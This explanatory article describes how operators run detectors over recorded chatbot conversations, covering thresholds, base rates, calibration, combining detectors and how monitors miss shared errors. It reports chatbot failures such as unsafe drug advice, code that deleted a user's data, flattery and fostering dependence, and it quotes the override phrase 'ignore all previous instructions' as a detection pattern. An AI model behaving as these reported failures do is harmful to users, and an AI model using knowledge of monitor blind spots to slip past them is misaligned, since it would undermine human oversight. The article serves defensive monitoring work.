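# Detecting harmful and false statements in chatbot conversation logs

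## How detectors are run over recorded conversations

Organisations that offer a chatbot usually keep a log of what users wrote and what the chatbot replied. The log shows how the chatbot behaves in real use, but nobody can read all of it. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, receives millions of messages a day. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the company's tool for studying these messages, adds that reading them is repetitive and can distress the people who do it. Operators therefore run detectors over the log. A detector is any automated system that checks all or part of a conversation and flags it if something may be wrong. A human reviewer then decides whether there is a problem.

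Waiting for users to complain would miss many failures. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used a large language model (LLM), the kind of system that powers chatbots, to assess 100,000 recorded ChatGPT conversations. The LLM found a failure in 63% of them, and in 79% of the failures the user gave no overt sign of a problem. These figures do not measure harm, because "failure" here includes replies that merely missed what the user wanted. They are consistent with the fact that users who believe a wrong answer have no reason to object to it.

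The main concern here is what the chatbot said. Many studies test the same methods on what users disclose, such as thoughts of suicide, and their results apply only indirectly to the chatbot's statements.

### From the log to a correction

Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin, a blood thinner, and the chatbot says yes. In fact, the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding.

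The service first stores the exchange, typically with the time and the model version. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that operators also record later incidents, fixes and how long they keep logs. Exchanges that were collected separately may need to be joined into conversations. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) joined 2.7 million separate exchanges with ChatGPT into about a million conversations by matching earlier text, internet addresses and browser details.

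The next step is to remove personal data. Zhao and colleagues used Microsoft's Presidio software, the spaCy language-processing library and their own rules to find names, phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers in at least ten languages. Anthropic's Clio normally shows analysts only summaries of groups of similar conversations, and discards groups that come from too few accounts. For safety work, Anthropic switches off some of these protections so that staff can trace violations to accounts, and it restricts the results to a few authorised people.

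The operator must also choose whether the detector reads a single claim ("ibuprofen is safe with warfarin"), a whole reply or a whole conversation. Single claims suit fact-checking, since a long reply may mix true and false statements. Problems that build up slowly are better judged from the whole conversation. Iris Content Guard, which the AI company Reflection built for reviewing logs, is a compromise that scores one message at a time but reads the earlier turns as context. It gives each message 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, *Iris Content Guard*, 2026). By default, it flags the message if any score reaches 0.5, but operators can change this threshold.

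A reviewer now reads the warfarin exchange and judges the reply wrong and dangerous. At Anthropic, only designated staff may read flagged conversations, and they do so in a secure environment. A human verdict like this can also serve as a reference label, which the operator uses to score the detector.

The last stage is to correct the chatbot. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) names two remedies: updating the reward models, which grade a model's answers during training, and changing the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a deployed chatbot. OpenAI's *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) adds that findings from past conversations can expose gaps in the company's written rules for its models. These corrections help the next person who asks about warfarin, but they come too late for the first, who has already read the answer.

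### Reviewing afterwards or blocking beforehand

A blocking filter tries to stop a bad reply before the user sees it. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, its automated tools check both prompts and replies, and may warn the user or block the response. Anthropic's tools can add instructions that steer a reply during the conversation or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply.

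Such filters have to be fast, because chatbots usually display a reply as they generate it. The streaming model in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) judges each token (a word or piece of a word) as it appears. The filter in *SentGuard* (2026) waits for a complete sentence and releases only text it has checked. It caught 90.5% of unsafe cases within two sentences, with a false positive rate of 7.41%. Both kinds of filter judge a reply before it is complete. According to *FreoStream* (2026), this causes them to block sensitive but harmless text and to miss some of the harmful text that users obtain with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training.

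Review after the fact can use the whole conversation and slower models. It can also draw on what happened next. In one case that Sheahan describes, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data but left the scope unclear, and the chatbot wrote code that deleted entire rows. The mistake became apparent only when the user came back to report that all the data was gone, and Sheahan notes that it would have been hard to detect without that message. The drawback is that such review comes too late to prevent this kind of loss. Large operators run detectors both during conversations and afterward.

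### What counts as harmful, and what counts as false

A harmful statement breaks a written rule or could injure someone. The share of statements a detector flags depends heavily on the rule it applies. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026) compares three classifiers on the same material. OpenAI's flagged 2% of the annotated items, Google's ShieldGemma 1%, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 28%. About nine-tenths of Llama Guard's flags fell under a rule that treats specialised medical, legal or financial advice as unsafe. Therapists routinely give advice, so the difference comes mostly from the classifiers' rules and is little evidence of which one interprets text more accurately.

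A false statement conflicts with the facts, or with a source that the chatbot was given, such as a document to summarise. A statement can conflict with one and not the other. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) give the example of a document that says the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. If a chatbot is asked what the document says and answers "Paris", it is right about the world but wrong about the document, so a detector would flag the answer if it checked the document but pass it if it checked an encyclopaedia. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses "hallucination" for both conflicts, whereas Bang and colleagues use it only for text that is inconsistent with the model's input or training data, and treat errors about the world as a separate problem.

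A reply can be harmful, false, both or neither. The reply about ibuprofen is both. "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899" is wrong by ten years but harmless. If a man who has threatened his former wife asks where she lives, and the chatbot gives him the correct address, the reply is true but harmful. "Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain" is neither harmful nor false.

Some problems only show across several replies. In one conversation that OpenAI's detectors flagged, the chatbot ended eight turns in a row with the same offer to continue, which would have been unremarkable if made once. More seriously, *Affective AI Safety* (2026) argues that harms such as over-dependence on a chatbot develop through gradual exposure, so a reviewer may find nothing objectionable in any individual reply. Other problems appear in a single reply, but late in the conversation. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu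 and colleagues (2026) drew up a code of conduct that, among other things, forbids chatbots to flatter users or to present themselves as a replacement for human company. They then searched real conversations of two to five turns and collected 229 in which the first reply followed the code but a later one broke it, so a detector that read only the first exchange would have missed them all.

### The main types of detector

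Word rules are the simplest type of detector. They flag text that matches a list of words or patterns, take little compute and are easy to inspect. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) ran eight categories of patterns over users' messages in 777,453 conversations, then had an LLM check a sample of the matches. It confirmed 82.4% of the sampled matches for jailbreak attempts but only 1.3% of those for identity-based hate. Phrases like "ignore all previous instructions" are rare in innocent messages, but offensive words also occur in quotations, fiction and translation requests. These match the same patterns as a user's own abuse, and the check counted them as false matches.

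Trained classifiers learn from labelled examples to output a score for each category. In *Detectors for Safe and Reliable LLMs*, Achintalwar, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues at IBM (2024) described an early library of small classifiers they had built, one for each kind of problem. It included detectors for open and veiled hate, for text unfaithful to a supplied source, and for advice whose danger is not obvious from its wording, such as looking for a gas leak with a lit match. The models had around 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and many could run without specialised chips. When IBM put the veiled-hate detector into an experimental tool with more than 25,000 internal users, it often flagged innocent text. The detectors also did badly on long replies, because most of the training examples were short. Iris Content Guard is also a trained classifier, but it uses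 about 3.2 billion parameters for each token, roughly a hundred times as many.

An LLM judge is a large language model that assesses another model's output according to a written prompt. The operator can change what it looks for by rewriting the prompt, without new training. It can also explain its verdict and follow a long conversation, which is how OpenAI found the Excel case. However, it needs more computation. Ovalle and colleagues compared their classifier with other models, most of them prompted with a written policy, and those models needed about 2 to 14 times as much computation per item.

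Operators can combine detectors, and may include a sentinel detector, which is set to over-flag so that it catches what the others miss.

### Four outcomes and three rates

Whatever its type, a detector can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. Take an invented log of 1,000 replies, 100 of which are real problems:

| | Real problem | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 (correct flags) | 45 (false positives) | 135 |
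| Not flagged | 10 (misses) | 855 (correct passes) | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real problems that the detector flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless replies that it flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are real problems, here 90 out of 135, or about 67%. Precision measures how much of the reviewers' reading will be worthwhile. Unlike the first two rates, it also depends on the base rate, the share of real problems in the log. The base rate is 10% in the table, but OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes the mental health conversations that raise safety concerns as extremely rare.

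Ovalle and colleagues report that Iris Content Guard caught 93.2% of harmful replies on Reflection's own benchmark when limited to flagging at most 5% of safe ones. They warn that false positive rates may differ on an operator's real traffic.

Tamkin and colleagues compared Anthropic's safety classifiers with a separate score from Claude, which they used in place of human judgment. The classifiers wrongly flagged some requests for help with CVs and some combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, although Anthropic's policy forbids such translations.

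None of the three rates can be calculated from a detector's output alone. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) notes that the share of items a system blocks is not an estimate of its errors, and that estimating them requires examples with known or independently judged labels. Misses are the hardest errors to count because nobody looks at the items that no detector flagged. The usual remedy is an unflagged sample, a random selection of passed items for people to read. In a small check by Zeng and colleagues, 4 of 29 user messages that neither their word rules nor a second detector had flagged turned out to be missed cases. With so few messages, the true share could be from about 5% to 31%.

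### Public collections of conversations

Most operators keep their logs private, so outside researchers rely heavily on two public collections. One of them, WildChat, holds 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Zhao and colleagues collected them by giving people free access to ChatGPT models (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) in return for consent to publish what they typed. The team ran two classifiers over the chatbot's turns. Detoxify, which is open source, flagged 3.91% as toxic and OpenAI's moderation service flagged 5.18%, but only 2.50% were flagged by both. The team read examples that only one classifier had flagged and found that most were toxic, so each classifier was missing problems that the other caught.

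The LMSYS-Chat-1M dataset contains one million conversations with 25 models. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) recorded them between April and August 2023 on a free website where visitors could compare chatbots. Each message carries the output of OpenAI's moderation service, which flagged something in about 5% of conversations. Zheng and colleagues also found many potentially harmful conversations that the service had not flagged. Visitors often came to test the models' limits, and they caution against treating rates from this traffic as typical of everyday use.

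Both collections are old for this field. WildChat has a larger successor with conversations up to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses only the part before September 2024, because the later months contain huge spikes of traffic that is mostly not conversation. The original still has some value as a stand-in for private logs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had recent OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations and compared the rate of bad behaviour in those replies with the rate in real ChatGPT use. The rates predicted from WildChat were off by a factor of three to four on average. For the kinds of failure most closely tied to agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools), the errors were about 37 times larger.

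## How rarity, thresholds and review capacity decide what is found

A detector that does well on a balanced test can still send reviewers mostly harmless conversations, because real problems are rare. Suppose a log holds 1,000,000 conversations and 1 in 1,000 contains a problem. A detector with 90% sensitivity flags 900 of the 1,000 problem conversations. If its false positive rate is 2%, it also flags 19,980 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Reviewers then receive 20,880 conversations, of which 4.3% contain a problem.

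The calculation is an application of Bayes' rule:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the share of the log that the detector flags correctly. The denominator adds the share that is harmless but flagged by mistake. When problems are rare, these mistakes make up most of the denominator. Perfect sensitivity would raise precision in this example only from 4.3% to 4.8%, whereas halving the false positive rate would raise it to 8.3%. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, concluded that the false positive rate also limits the performance of software that looks for break-ins to computer systems.

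The operator can reduce the false positives by raising the threshold, at the price of more misses:

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 0.1% |
| Real problems flagged | 900 | 600 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 19,980 | 999 |
| Total flagged | 20,880 | 1,599 |
| Precision | 4.3% | 37.5% |
| Problems missed | 100 | 400 |

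At three minutes per conversation, reviewers need about 1,044 hours to read everything flagged at the looser threshold and about 80 hours at the stricter one. With the looser threshold they find 300 more problems, or one for every 64 additional flags. Precision alone is not enough to decide whether the extra reading is worthwhile.

### Three ways to set a threshold

One way to set the threshold for review is to weigh the effort of reading a conversation against the harm of missing a problem, with both measured on the same scale. If a conversation has probability p of being a real problem, the expected harm of leaving it unread is p times the harm of a miss. Review is therefore worthwhile when p exceeds the effort of a review divided by the harm of a miss. If a review counts as 5 and a miss as 500, the threshold is 1%.

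With these costs, the looser setting in the table is cheaper, even though more than 95% of its flags are false. Its reviews and misses cost 154,400 in total, compared with 207,995 for the stricter setting.

The rule assumes that the detector's scores are true probabilities and that the operator can assign a cost to a miss. The costs must also make sense together. If a miss cost less than a review, for example, no conversation would be worth reading. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) examines this condition in general. The simple version of the rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every problem they read. If they recognise only 80%, the threshold rises from 1% to 1.25%. The cost of a miss should include only harm that a review could still prevent. When a user has already lost data, that means mostly the harm to later users.

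The choice of detector also depends on how serious a miss is compared with a false positive. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested older open models as content moderators on seven sets of examples. OLMo-2-7B wrongly flagged 10% of harmless items and missed 54% of harmful ones, while Qwen2.5-32B wrongly flagged 19% and missed 9%. If 5% of items are harmful and both errors count equally, OLMo does better on Hu's formula for combining the two errors, because harmless items are so much more numerous. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false positive, Qwen does better.

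An operator with a fixed number of reviewers may prefer to start from how many conversations they can read. The detector ranks conversations by score, and the reviewers work down from the top until their time runs out. The ranking must be good, but the scores need not be accurate probabilities. In the example, reviewers with time for 1,599 conversations would find 600 problems. However, if a faulty update doubled the number of problems overnight, they would still read only 1,599 conversations and would miss more problems. The operator can use the cost rule to check whether there are enough reviewers. If the rule gives a threshold of 1%, and the last conversation they have time for still has a 3% chance of being a problem, adding reviewers would be worth the cost.

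The remaining approach is to set a target for one of the error rates. Ovalle and colleagues, for example, limited false positives to 5%. Allowing 10% would have raised Iris Content Guard's sensitivity from 93.2% to 97.5%. A 5% limit can look stricter than it is, since it would allow up to 49,950 harmless conversations to be flagged in the example log. Setting a minimum sensitivity instead limits the share of cases missed, but not the number of flags.

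Either target is reliable only if the labelled sample used to set the threshold resembles the log. For a sensitivity target, the sample must also contain many real problems. If it has only 20, one more miss lowers the estimated sensitivity by five percentage points.

### Different thresholds for different harms

Different kinds of harm should have different thresholds if some misses are much worse than others. If a review still costs 5 and missing a rude reply costs 20, a reviewer should read a reply only when the probability that it is rude exceeds 25%. If missing encouragement to suicide costs 50,000, the threshold falls to 0.01%.

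When Ovalle and colleagues applied one threshold to all of Iris Content Guard's scores, it caught all 75 harmful replies about fraud but only 85 of 97 about biological weapons. Because the classifier scores each category separately, an operator can lower the threshold where a miss would do the most damage. But false positives add up across categories. Fourteen thresholds that each flag 1% of harmless replies could together flag up to 14% of them.

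Severity also matters when reviewers can read only a fixed number of replies. With the severity weights above, a reply with a 2% chance of encouraging suicide has an expected harm of 1,000, while one with a 60% chance of being rude has an expected harm of 12. Reviewers should read the first reply before the second, although its probability is much lower.

### Turning scores into probabilities

The cost rule works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that a score of 0.01 corresponds to a 1% chance of a problem. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes calibration from accuracy. A detector that gave every conversation in the example log a score of 0.001 would be perfectly calibrated but would not help find problems.

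Platt scaling is a common way to calibrate a detector. The operator takes labelled conversations that played no part in training and runs the detector over them, which gives a raw score s for each. A fitting procedure then looks for the two numbers, A and B, that make this formula agree best with the labels:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(A × s + B))

The formula describes an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. B shifts the curve and A sets its steepness. A is normally negative, so a higher score gives a higher probability. Suppose the fit gives A = −6 and B = 5. A raw score of 0.9 then becomes a probability of 60%, and 0.5 becomes 12%. The 1% threshold from the cost rule corresponds to a raw score of about 0.07, so an operator who kept a default threshold of 0.5 would miss many conversations worth reading.

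With few labelled problems, the curve fitted by Platt scaling can become too steep. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a remedy that softens the labels. With 20 real problems in the sample, each counts as 21/22, or about 0.95, instead of 1. According to *Classifier Calibration* (2021), Platt scaling can also make calibration worse if its S-shaped curve doesn't suit the detector. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) lists isotonic regression as an alternative, which assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises.

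Expected calibration error measures how far the scores are from observed frequencies. The operator sorts labelled items into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the share of real problems there. Here is an invented sample of 1,000 items:

| Items in bin | Average score | Real problems | Gap | Gap × share of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.05 | 16 (2%) | 0.03 | 0.024 |
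| 150 | 0.40 | 30 (20%) | 0.20 | 0.030 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 30 (60%) | 0.30 | 0.015 |

The last column adds up to an expected calibration error of 0.069. The largest gap contributes least to the total because its bin has only 50 items. In a real log nearly all scores are low, so the total can be tiny even if the high scores are badly wrong. Operators should look at each bin, especially those around the threshold.

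A model with a low calibration error can still be a poor detector. In Hu's tests, OLMo had the lowest calibration error of the five ranked models, 0.127, but missed 54% of harmful items.

All six general-purpose models that Hu tested were overconfident. Hu corrected them with temperature scaling, a simpler relative of Platt scaling that fits one number per model, and calibration error fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6. The ranking of items stayed the same, as did every verdict at the usual cutoff of 50%. Calibration therefore doesn't help an operator who reads only the top of the list, but it can change many flags for one who uses a 1% threshold because misses are much worse than false alarms.

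All but the crudest of these methods need labelled examples. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) notes that moderators may not have them, especially for unusual user messages or replies from unfamiliar models.

### Why an LLM judge is hard to adjust

An LLM judge that answers only "yes" or "no" has no threshold to adjust. The operator can make the judge stricter by rewriting the prompt, but cannot use its answers to select exactly the 1,599 most suspicious conversations.

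Asking the judge how confident it is can leave few thresholds to choose from. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, had the model Qwen3-32B label film reviews as positive or negative and state its confidence. It used only eight different confidence values and gave exactly 95% for more than half of the reviews, so the possible thresholds were far apart. Setting aside the least confident 23.6% of reviews gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest, but reaching 98% required the next threshold, which set aside 39.7%.

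*The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) reports the same problem across 25 combinations of model and test set. The models' stated confidence generally ranked cases well but took only 1 to 13 distinct values. Calibration cannot add values, because it gives items with the same score the same probability.

Some models can provide a finer score. Before an LLM writes "yes" or "no", it assigns a probability to each possible next token. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) computes a continuous score by dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Most of this detail is lost when the judge reports only its verdict. Merdjanovska and colleagues applied a similar idea to stated confidence. Instead of using only the number the model wrote, such as "95", they averaged the digits it might have written, weighted by their probabilities.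 This produced at least 630 distinct values on each test set, and reaching 98% accuracy on the film reviews then required setting aside only 28.1% of them.

Token probabilities also have problems, because some commercial services do not reveal them and models that reason at length before answering tend to give values close to 0 or 1. Ovalle and colleagues found that one such model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, caught 78.6% of harmful replies when allowed to flag up to 10% of safe ones, but only 31.0% when the limit was 5%. Iris Content Guard's detection rate fell by only 4.3 percentage points under the same change.

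Token probabilities may also be badly calibrated. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge compared pairs of answers. Among pairs where its token probabilities for one answer averaged 0.98, that answer was better 61% of the time. The judge's stated probabilities were better calibrated. In their top bin, they averaged 0.88, and the favoured answer was better 76% of the time. Hu also found that stated confidence was better calibrated, but that token probabilities were better at ranking items by how likely the verdict was to be wrong. Labelled data can correct poor calibration but cannot separate tied scores, so token probabilities are usually the better starting point, provided that they do not cluster near 0 and 1.

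### From a test set to a real log

A random sample of 5,000 conversations from the example log would contain about five real problems, too few to measure sensitivity. Researchers therefore use test sets with a higher proportion of problems, which makes precision look much better than it will be in use.

In Ovalle and colleagues' test set, 24% of the replies are harmful. With its false positive rate limited to 5%, Iris Content Guard flagged 969 harmful replies and at most 164 safe ones, a precision of about 86%. An operator can estimate precision in a real log by using Bayes' rule to combine the measured sensitivity and false positive rate with the log's own base rate. If 1 in 1,000 conversations contains a problem, precision drops to about 1.8%.

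*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) reports a similar drop in precision for detectors of false citations in scientific papers. Slightly more than half of the citations in its main test set were false. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 47.6% of the false citations and 5.0% of the genuine ones, which gives a precision of about 92% on that set. At a base rate of 2%, which Kim and colleagues consider realistic, precision falls to about 16%. The order of the detectors hardly changed across base rates from 1% to 5%. At any given base rate, precision depends on the ratio of sensitivity to false positive rate, so a test set can still show which detector is more precise.

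Calibrated scores also need correcting when problems are rarer in the log than in the calibration set. Suppose half the conversations in a calibration set are problems, and a conversation scores 50%. That score equals the set's base rate, so it isn't evidence either way. In a log where 1 conversation in 1,000 is a problem, the same conversation would have a 0.1% probability of being one.

The correction assumes that problems in the test set are as hard to detect as those in the log, and that the harmless items in both are equally easy to mistake for problems. Both assumptions can be wrong. Ovalle and colleagues deliberately included borderline but harmless requests, so the false positive rate on everyday conversations could be lower than in their test. Kim and colleagues made most of their false citations by altering real records or having a model invent them, and these may differ from the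 false citations that authors submit.

The operator may not know the base rate. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to LLM judges, works backwards from the share of conversations that the detector flags:

base rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

In the example, the detector flags 2.088% of the log. Subtracting the 2% false positive rate leaves 0.088%, and dividing by 88% gives the correct base rate of 0.1%. But if the false positive rate were really 1.9%, the same share of flags would imply a base rate of 0.21%, more than twice as high. If it were 2.1%, the estimate would be negative. A small error in the false positive rate can therefore make the estimate badly wrong when the problem is rare. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the estimate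 becomes much less stable as the judge gets weaker.

The formula fails completely if the detector flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with a commercial chatbot in which an LLM judge flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The formula's estimate for that batch was zero or less. Reviewing a sample of the unflagged conversations is the better check in such a case.

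### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

An operator who wants to miss at most 10% of problems might choose a threshold that misses exactly 10% in a labelled sample. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains why this doesn't guarantee a miss rate of 10% or less beyond the sample, where chance variation may have made the threshold look better than it is. The method in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) adds a small safety margin to allow for this.

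Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply it to detectors that watch a model's output as it appears, and test it on mathematical solutions and harmful conversations. For misses, the rule is simple. With n labelled problems, the operator chooses the highest threshold for which

(number missed + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ target miss rate

Suppose an operator has 99 labelled problems and wants to miss at most 10% of new ones. The operator ranks the 99 by score and sets the threshold at the tenth lowest, so the detector misses at most nine of them. A new problem from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The detector misses it only if it lands in the bottom ten, so the chance of a miss is at most 10%.

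The extra 1 in the formula matters most for small samples. With nine labelled problems, the threshold must catch all nine. With fewer than nine, no threshold based on the scores can guarantee a miss rate of 10% or less, so the detector would have to flag everything.

The guarantee holds on average over many samples. For a single sample of 99 problems, the true miss rate will usually be between about 5% and 17%. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stricter version, which keeps the miss rate below the target in, for example, 95% of samples. This version needs a lower threshold, which produces more flags, and it usually needs a larger sample.

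Both versions assume that the labelled problems are exchangeable with future ones, meaning that they could all have come from the same draw, in any order. Operators can easily break this assumption by collecting labelled problems from past flags, which leave out the problems that the detector tends to miss. A random sample avoids this, but at 1 problem per 1,000 conversations, people would have to read about 99,000 conversations to find 99 problems.

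Changes over time can also violate this assumption. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of genuine citations in their main test set but 76% of genuine citations to newer papers, many of which appeared after its training data ended. The detector may also change. When they repeated a test of Claude Opus 4.7 through the same outside service four months later, its false positive rate had risen from 7.2% to 15.4%. An operator who had fixed a threshold in the first month would have needed newly labelled data to notice the increase. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends conformal risk control to data that violate the assumption, but no method can guarantee an error rate under arbitrary, unmeasured change.

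The standard method also requires an error measure that moves in only one direction as the threshold changes. The number of misses meets this requirement because lowering the threshold never increases it, but precision can rise or fall as the detector flags more. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that control is still possible for measures like precision if the labelled sample is large enough relative to the number of thresholds considered.

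A valid guarantee on the share of problems missed does not make a weak detector useful. If the detector's scores barely distinguish problematic conversations from harmless ones, it has to flag most of the log to miss fewer than 10% of the problems.

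## Combining detectors, and using one that over-flags on purpose

Lowering a detector's threshold finds more problems but also produces more false positives, and it still misses problems that the detector scores as almost certainly harmless. A second detector may find those problems if the two make different mistakes. How much the second detector adds also depends on the rule for combining their results.

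### Rules for combining verdicts

The simplest rules for combining detectors count how many flag a conversation. An "any" rule flags the conversation if at least one detector does, an "all" rule if every detector does, and a majority rule if more than half do.

Take detectors that each have 80% sensitivity and a 2% false positive rate, and suppose for now that their errors are independent. Two of them both miss a problem with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so "any" has a sensitivity of 96%. Both pass a harmless conversation with probability 0.98 × 0.98 = 96.04%, which leaves a false positive rate of 3.96%. Under "all", the sensitivity is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and the false positive rate is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04%. In a log of 1,000,000 conversations with 1,000 problems, the rules compare as follows:

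| Rule | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Real problems flagged | Harmless flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 80% | 2% | 800 | 19,980 | 4% |
| Any of two | 96% | 3.96% | 960 | 39,560 | 2% |
| All of two | 64% | 0.04% | 640 | 400 | 62% |
| Majority of three | 89.6% | 0.12% | 896 | 1,183 | 43% |

A majority vote of three detectors produces fewer false positives and fewer false negatives than a single detector. This works because the detectors' errors are independent, so two of them rarely make the same mistake.

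When many detectors check the same message, the number that flag it, or "votes", can serve as a score. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) describes an ensemble of 97 classifiers for comments on Reddit, a discussion site. The ensemble flagged a comment if at least 80 classifiers did. The researchers set this threshold low on purpose because people would check the flagged comments. In a hand-checked sample, 9.5% of comments with 80 to 84 votes broke a rule, as did 12% of those with 85 to 89 votes and 28% of those with 90 or more.

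A weighted score lets a reliable detector count for more than a poor one. The operator multiplies each detector's score by a weight, adds the results and flags the conversation if the sum exceeds a threshold. If the detectors are independent, the operator can calculate suitable weights from their error rates. A detector with 80% sensitivity and a 2% false positive rate flags problem conversations at 40 times the rate of harmless ones, so its flag multiplies the odds of a problem by 40. Flags from two such detectors multiply the odds by 1,600. If the odds start at 1 to 999, two flags raise the probability of a problem to 62%, which is the precision of the "all" rule in the table.

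A cascade runs detectors one after another to save computation. Typically, the first detector uses little computation and checks everything, while the second uses more but checks only what the first flagged. If the cascade flags an item only when both detectors flag it, the results are the same as under the "all" rule.

LLM judges can also exchange arguments before they decide. *DialogGuard* (2025) compares several ways of combining judges to detect psychological harms in chatbot replies. Debate between judges had higher sensitivity but over-flagged borderline cases. Majority voting, or having a second judge correct the first, gave a better balance between sensitivity and over-flagging.

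### When detectors miss the same problems

Real detectors are seldom independent. Suppose detectors A and B each catch 80 of 100 problems, but B catches only 6 of the 20 that A misses. The "any" rule then catches 86 problems and misses 14, whereas with independent detectors it would catch 96 and miss 4. B's other 74 catches are problems that A also catches, so the "all" rule has a sensitivity of 74%, compared with 64% for independent detectors.

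The two detectors now give the same verdict on 88 of the 100 problems, whereas independent detectors would agree on 68. An operator who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would trust this pair more, even though it leaves more problems undetected.

False positives can overlap too. If B also flags half of the harmless conversations that A flags by mistake, the "all" rule has a false positive rate of 1% instead of 0.04%. Two flags then multiply the odds of a problem by 74 instead of 1,600, so the probability of a problem is 7% instead of 62%. The operator can account for this overlap by fitting the weights jointly on labelled conversations, which gives little extra weight to a detector that mostly repeats another.

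Similar training is one reason for shared mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different developers. The two best models on the market may therefore share more mistakes than one would expect of models from different developers.

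Classifiers can miss the same violations because none of them was trained on the relevant rule. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) tests classifiers on a rule that forbids agreeing to help with a harmful request, even if the reply itself contains nothing harmful. On one set of replies, two classifiers trained only on categories of harmful content had about 12 percentage points lower sensitivity for this rule than for the rules they had learned. A third classifier, whose training covered the rule, caught 91% of cases.

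Detectors can also share a mistake because they receive the same input and instructions. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, Gun (2026) had four LLMs look for numerical limits in loan terms reported by American companies. All four read the same selected passages with the same prompt. Other LLMs then read a sample of the reports in full and found a limit in 16 of 220 reports in which all four had found none. Gun estimates that all four miss about one in eight of the reports that state a limit, though the exact rate is uncertain because the reference labels also came from LLMs. Each of the 16 misses came from something the models shared, such as the choice of passages or the prompt's definition of a limit.

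Gun's explanation is that each model's output consists of the true value, an error common to all the models and an error specific to that model. Comparing two outputs cancels the true value and the common error, so the disagreement rate reflects only the models' individual errors. Reviewing only the conversations on which detectors disagree would therefore miss the errors they share. If four detectors read only a chatbot's last reply, giving one of them the whole conversation might reveal harm that built up over earlier turns, but adding a fifth that also reads only the last reply won't.

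Adding more judges has quickly diminishing returns. If judges' errors all have the same correlation r with one another, averaging n judges removes only as much noise as averaging this many independent ones:

effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

At a correlation of 0.4, nine judges provide as much information as about 2.1 independent ones, and adding more judges never raises that above 2.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result, with nine LLM judges from seven model families providing about as much information as two independent votes. Judges beyond the fifth added almost nothing. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, so the figure may differ for harmful replies.

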